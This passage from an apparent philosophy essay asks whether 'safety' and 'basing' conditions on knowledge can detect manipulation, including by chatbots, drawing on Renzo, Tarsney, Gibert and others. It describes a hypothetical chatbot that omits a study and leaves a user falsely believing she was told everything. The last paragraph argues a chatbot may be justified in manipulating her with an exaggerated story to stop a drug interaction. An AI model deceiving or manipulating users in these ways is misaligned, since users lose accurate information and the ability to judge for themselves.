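One might object that safety and basing are the wrong kind of standard because they are conditions on knowledge, and manipulation can wrong a person even if it leaves her with knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few philosophers think manipulation is wrong only when it harms its victim. It describes Massimo Renzo's view that a manipulator serves his own ends by using another person's ability to respond to reasons. On this view, he does so even if his end is to make her happy, because he still hasn't treated her as free to choose her own ends. The explanation applies whether or not her beliefs are false.

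The objection is right that a safe and well-based belief doesn't make the influence legitimate. Rational manipulation shows this, and so does the invented story that frightens Mara into reading the leaflet in the box. But a person manipulated into knowing one thing often ends up with another belief that isn't knowledge. When the chatbot leaves out the study, Mara comes to know that the juice is a problem, but she probably also believes, falsely, that the chatbot has told her everything important it knows about the question. Green's voters are wrong about why she is running, and the victim in "Trust Me" is right about her adviser only by luck.

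Testers could therefore apply the two conditions to the beliefs people form about the persuader, as well as those they form about the subject. For example, they could ask users whether a chatbot gave them both sides, and compare the answers with what it left out. None of these philosophers proposes this, but it would let testers use the conditions to identify many cases of manipulation by good arguments.

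It wouldn't cover all of them. Tarsney points out that people can be aware that an advertisement is manipulating them, and the target of a guilt trip often knows what is going on. If a company told Mara about the implant and then installed it against her will, she would have no false beliefs about where her opinions came from, but the company would still have wronged her because she hadn't agreed to it.

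According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sophie Gibert argues, more radically, that manipulation is never wrong in itself, but only because it infringes some other right. If so, we could not tell from a test of manipulation alone whether a chatbot had wronged somebody, and safety and basing would be no worse off than rival tests. The difficulty for Gibert is finding such a right in every case of wrongful manipulation, including Breakey's, without inventing one for the purpose.

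Influence can also fail the tests and still be justified. The Encyclopedia's example is a man who manipulates a friend into keeping her resolution to leave an abusive partner. He may have done the right thing on balance, though it would have been better to find another way. Suppose Mara has just taken her felodipine, is holding the glass of juice and is ignoring the chatbot. The chatbot may be justified in stopping her with an exaggerated story about a man who collapsed at breakfast, but it should then tell her what it exaggerated and explain how the juice affects the drug.
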